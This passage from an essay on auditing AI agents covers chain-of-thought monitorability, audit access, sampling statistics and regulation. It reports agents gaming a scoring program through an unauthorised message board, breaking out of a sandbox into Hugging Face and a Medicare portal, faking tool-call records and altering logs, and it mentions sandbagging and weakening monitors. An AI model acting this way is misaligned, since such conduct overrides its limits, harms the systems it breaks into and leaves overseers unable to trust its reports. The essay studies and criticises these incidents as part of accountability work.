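But a trace can be necessary for a task and still leave out a reason that matters, as Arcuschin and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. An agent may have to write out the sums for a 12-month payment plan, but it doesn't have to write that it chose the stricter of two plans because of the postcode. The trace is therefore better evidence of how the agent carried out a task than of why it preferred one option to another. In the PocketOS case, a full trace would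 probably have shown how the agent found the token and planned the deletion, but it might not have shown why the agent chose deletion over asking the user.

METR's argument applies poorly to the refusal in the hardship case because the decision was easy. The agent only had to find two failed plans and apply rule 7, which a current model could do without writing out its reasoning.

Models may also need a written trace for fewer tasks over time. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage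 of training.

A supplier that switches to a newer model therefore cannot assume the old disclosure rate still applies, and would have to run the 200 pairs again. Even if the new agent wrote much less about its reasons, or nothing, the supplier could still count how many decisions changed with the postcode.

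## Auditing an agent's decisions from outside

The electricity supplier could run all of these tests itself, but the customer would then have to trust it to report the results. An external audit gives the work to an independent outsider. The auditor has to settle the scope and the standard, get access to evidence, select decisions and read them, reach a finding and publish it.

Many audits change nothing. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some held anyone to account. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives a successful example, in which the British data regulator fined TikTok for misusing children's data. It also warns of "audit-washing", where a powerful organisation uses an audit to appear accountable when it is not.

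### Scope and standard

An auditor could examine the refusal of 3 March alone, every refusal in the past year, or everything the supplier does with the agent. Examining one refusal can show whether the agent broke rule 12, but not whether it treats other households the same way. Examining only the agent would miss the billing system, which turned the refusal into a threat of disconnection.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system after testing only part of it. An auditor makes this error by testing a staging version of a product when customers use a version with different tools or filters. Brundage and colleagues focus on the companies that build the most capable models, and want auditors to examine each company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.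 They also warn that a narrow scope lets a company keep its commitments in form only. The auditor should therefore be free to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up.

The auditor also needs a standard to judge the decision against, in the version that applied on the day. Birhane and colleagues note that standards range from general principles to exact thresholds, such as the four-fifths rule for hiring tools. Under that American guideline, if a tool selects 50% of the men who apply, it should select at least 40% of the women. Almost any supplier can claim to meet a principle like "treat customers fairly". Exact rules are harder to argue with, but following them may not achieve their purpose. A supplier could explain to every refused customer how to object and still cut off a man's oxygen.

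Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. Otherwise, an auditor who finds three violations can decide that three is acceptable.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Later proposals build on the argument about access that Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while running), and can retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, documents, training data and the company's own test results.

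One objection to relying on black-box access is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. Another is that the auditor cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. A third is that a developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats black-box access as only the minimum, but lists as an advantage that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for agents, because the live agent may have different instructions, tools and data from the one the auditor queries, and may behave differently if it recognises a test.

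In the hardship case, each kind of evidence would answer different questions.

| Evidence | What the auditor could establish | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | How the agent treats new requests, and whether the postcode changes its answer | What it did on 3 March |
| Action log | That it looked up the account, refused the plan and started the countdown | Why it refused, and anything the log omits |
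| Raw reasoning trace | Whether it wrote anything about the oxygen concentrator before refusing | Any reason it did not write down |
| Model's internals | Whether the model had registered the concentrator at all | Whether the refusal was fair, and who should have prevented it |
| Documents and staff | Who wrote rule 7, what the tests showed and what managers knew | What the agent did in this case |

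The entry for internals is the most optimistic, because researchers can detect some information in a model's activations but cannot read its reasons from them. Casper and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model is dangerous. White-box access is very valuable for that purpose, since retraining can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary questions never reveal. An auditor judging a past refusal would learn more from the log, the trace and an interview with whoever wrote rule 7.

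Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading models had no more access than ordinary users.

### Obstacles to seeing and repeating a decision

The supplier may have no raw reasoning trace to hand over, only a summary and an encrypted copy like those that Codex receives. The summary may leave out a sentence that matters, and the supplier couldn't tell. The supplier can store the encrypted copy in case a court later orders the provider to decrypt it, but agreeing on auditors' access in the contract would be safer.

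Repeating the decision is often harder still. If the developer withdrew the model in September and the audit starts in November, the auditor can give the customer's request to the replacement model, but this tests only the replacement. A fair repeat needs the original model and the same instructions, tools and account data. The supplier can save all of these if the model is open-weight. Otherwise, it needs the developer to keep old versions of the model available.

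The evidence may also belong to several companies. The supplier has the account history, the product maker may have the harness's records, and the developer may have the trace. An auditor hired by the supplier has no automatic right to see what the other two hold.

Companies have legitimate reasons to refuse access, since a model's weights are valuable and other customers' messages are private. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test on a model without being able to copy it. Brundage and colleagues add practices from company mergers, such as "clean teams" who may read confidential papers but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. They also mention a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute of secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Simpler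 measures, such as leaving out names, can do much to protect personal data. The auditor has to know that someone at the address depends on an oxygen concentrator, but not who he is.

A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. Brundage and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly to seem less dangerous than it is. The hardship agent might instead take more care over a request that looks invented. Tests that use real requests with small changes are harder to recognise. Auditors can avoid the problem by examining decisions the agent has already made about real customers.

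### How many decisions to read

An auditor who reads a random sample of an agent's past decisions and finds no violations of a rule can estimate an upper limit on how often the agent breaks it. Suppose the sample contains 300 decisions. If the agent broke the rule in a proportion *p* of all its decisions, the chance of finding no violations would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, this is about 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

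An auditor who finds no violations can estimate an upper limit on the violation rate by dividing 3 by the number of decisions checked. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 decisions with no violation. If the auditor catches only 80% of violations, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like 0.8 in 1,000, so the number rises to 3 ÷ 0.0008 = 3,750. At ten minutes each, that takes 625 hours, or almost 16 weeks for one person working full time.

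The supplier's agent settles 1,000 requests a day, so a violation rate of 1% would mean 3,650 violations a year. "No violations in 300 decisions" sounds much more reassuring than that annual figure. A single violation among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6%.

The auditor also learns very little about rare cases from a random sample. If 20 of the 1,000 daily requests involve a threat to someone's health or home, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if the auditor finds no violation in those six, the violation rate among such cases could still be as high as 39%. The auditor should therefore draw a second sample of 300 from these cases alone. There are about 7,300 of them a year, so this is feasible if the supplier can identify them. If the supplier relies on the agent to label them, the sample will miss the cases the agent overlooked.

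The list the auditor samples from matters for the same reason. A decision missing from the agent's log cannot appear in a sample of that log, so it is better to build the list from the billing system or the customers' messages. The auditor should get the complete list, protected against later changes, before choosing the random numbers, because a supplier that knew which 300 decisions the auditor would read could alter their records.

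### People and models as readers

The auditor can estimate the reader's catch rate by planting 50 known violations among the records and counting how many the reader finds. If the reader finds 40, the observed rate is 80%, but with 50 planted cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. At 67%, ruling out a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,500 decisions instead of the 3,750 needed at 80%. The planted cases also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overestimate the catch rate.

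A language model can read thousands of records in the time a person needs for a few, but current evidence suggests that it should not make the final judgment. In Dai and colleagues' test with altered agent records, one model missed about half of the altered records, while another caught most of them but also flagged many clean ones. If two models had the same error rates with rule violations, and 100 of 10,000 decisions contained a violation, the first would miss about 50 violations, and the second would catch most of them but also flag many of the 9,900 compliant decisions.

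| | Cautious model | Suspicious model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 49 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Clean decisions flagged | 495 | 4,158 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9% | 2% |
| Time for a person to check the flags, at ten minutes each | 91 hours | 707 hours |

Using either model would take less time than the 1,667 hours a person would need to read everything. But an auditor who read only what the cautious model flagged would miss half the violations. Also reading a random sample of the unflagged decisions would let the auditor estimate how many violations the model missed.

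The choice of model can also affect the auditor's independence. If the auditor uses a model from the same developer as the agent, the two may share blind spots. For example, an auditing model that treats rule 7 as decisive is unlikely to flag an agent that did the same. The auditor can partly check for this by testing the model on planted violations or by trying a model from a second developer.

### From the finding to the published report

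The auditor can find that the agent complied, that it broke a rule, or that the evidence is inconclusive. An inconclusive finding is a problem when the supplier caused it by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, and cite existing standards in financial auditing. Financial auditors in that position may qualify their opinion or decline to give one, which is fairer than declaring a violation nobody has seen. The auditor should then state in the published finding that the supplier refused access, or readers may assume that the agent complied.

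Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how far readers can rely on it. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies and give cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
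| Moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

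In January 2026 they thought only limited assurance was achievable immediately, and expected moderate assurance to become achievable during the year. An audit of one supplier's hardship agent should cost far less, but the levels are still a useful warning, because an auditor who took the supplier's records on trust would do little to reassure a customer who suspected they were falsified.

The company should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, with its objections and the auditor's replies on record. The full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. The public would get a summary, which the company could write itself if the auditor attested that it was fair. That arrangement protects secrets, but it lets the company choose the emphasis, and most readers will see only the summary. The auditor would be in a stronger position if it wrote the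 summary and let the company request specific deletions. An average across 300 decisions won't help the hardship customer, so someone also has to tell her what the audit found about her own case.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Birhane and colleagues count any auditor under contract to the target as "internal", even a separate firm. Their external auditors have no such contract and are typically researchers and campaigners who choose their own targets, struggle to get the information they need and risk retaliation from the company. Brundage and colleagues accept a paid firm as independent if it meets certain conditions. The stricter definition excludes auditors with a real conflict of interest, but those who satisfy it will rarely see a raw trace or interview anyone.

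Paying an auditor the same fee whatever the result removes only the most obvious conflict of interest, because an auditor who hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few leading AI companies to audit that a specialist firm could easily exceed that threshold.

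Their other safeguards include banning lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and waiting periods for people who move between auditor and company. They would also like to end the auditor's direct financial dependence on the company, but leave the method to further research. A regulator could collect a fee from every supplier and assign the auditors itself. Suppliers could then no longer choose a lenient firm, although a regulator may also lack expertise or be too close to the industry.

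Control over publication matters as much as money. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments of AI are usually done under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and developers can heavily influence their timing, scope and publication. Standard terms would make such influence harder. Many of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to look carefully at the conditions they set for themselves, though it does not make their criticism of current practice wrong.

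### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a review by outsiders who could read the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered their questions.

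According to a summary of the findings by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on a test of hacking ability. They found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and 700 agents joined in. Hugging Face's own records could show that somebody had broken in, but an investigator needed the transcripts to learn that the intruders were agents trying to cheat on a test.

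The review was also limited to a period that OpenAI defined. In a letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar writes that agents first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. All three dates fall before the review period. OpenAI concedes in its own technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The review's scope made it hard to determine whether the company should have stopped the tests sooner, which is important for assigning responsibility.

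Redwood also states that the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and that checking its claims was outside their task. OpenAI could redact the reviewers' report. METR addressed this by stating that, except where noted, the company "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is a good practice for other auditors to copy, because readers learn about deletions without seeing what was deleted.

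Three people reading a thousand transcripts in six days would each have to read about 55 a day, and an agent's transcript can be very long. OpenAI gave them an unusually large allowance for running models so they could analyse the material quickly. The transcripts were also not fully reliable. Casar writes that investigators caught agents faking records of tool calls and trying to alter logs, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports such fakes in 7% of the transcripts examined. Reviewers therefore needed a record that the agents could not write to.

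According to noze, METR took no payment. That removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access, and a harsh report could make other companies less willing to give it access. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the industry reportedly includes METR, so METR may also have to answer questions about its work.

METR wants future investigators to have more access. According to The Decoder, its requests include running every model involved, reproducing the behaviour in similar situations, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. For deeper investigations, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. A deployer's auditor could not do most of this without the developer's help.

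The review was closer to an accident investigation than an audit, because it set out to explain the agents' behaviour and did not judge OpenAI against a standard. It is still good evidence that outsiders can learn a lot from raw traces in a few days. But air accident investigators in most countries have the legal power to decide what to examine, while METR had no such power and worked by invitation.

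### The Medicare portal breach

An outside review can begin only after someone outside learns of the incident. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in parliament. Somebody had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

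| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that its site had a weakness | 88 |

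OpenAI found the incident by searching what it described as billions of past agent runs, so the size of the search explains at least part of the first delay. The search was also a serious effort to find past misconduct. It is less clear why the company then took almost a month to tell the agency. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days later.

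OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Services Australia checked its own site for the weakness, but OpenAI held the records of the agent's instructions, its reasoning and any other sites it had tried. The company offered to brief the agency and share supporting evidence, but the agency could not independently verify that it had seen everything. A private person would have been worse off. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, warns that someone whose privacy an AI system invades may be unable to get evidence of what the company behind it did.

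Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a statement about another incident, argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. That is fair, but a company doesn't need an industry standard to promptly tell a government agency that it has broken into the agency's website.

An Australian government review made 18 recommendations, including that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 in November but did not release the review's findings, so the public has to rely on the government's account as well as OpenAI's. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports no reporting rule or start date yet. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, with legislation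 expected in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### Powers to inspect

A regulator with the power to inspect does not need the provider's consent. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

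The Commission had not opened a formal investigation under these powers by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned, as soon as that month, to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had both broken out of tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on sale to the public but not the internal tests in which the Hugging Face attack began.

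American federal law does not yet grant a comparable power. On 23 July 2026, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. The bill, the FRONTIER Act, is numbered H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

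Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that a measure with outside audits was among the AI bills that had cleared committee, but that none had reached the House floor. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill lacks records made at the time of the events and truly independent verification. Accreditation can help keep out incompetent auditors, but even an accredited auditor has little to examine if the developer has already deleted the traces.

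Some American states have moved faster. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by a group that campaigns for such laws, describes measures passed in 2026:

- Illinois requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access and on publishing the results.
- California is setting up a register of AI auditors and will bar anyone who is not on it from conducting an AI audit. A second law starts work on standards for them.
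- Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

These laws and bills mostly concern the companies that build the most capable models. They would do little for the hardship customer, whose complaint is about how an electricity supplier used one. The GDPR, an older law, gives her more help. She can complain to her country's data protection authority without paying or hiring a lawyer. The authority can order the supplier to hand over information, enter its premises and audit how it handles personal data. It could ask for the action log, the message about the oxygen concentrator and the name of whoever should have reviewed the account, but it could not make the supplier produce a reasoning trace it never received.
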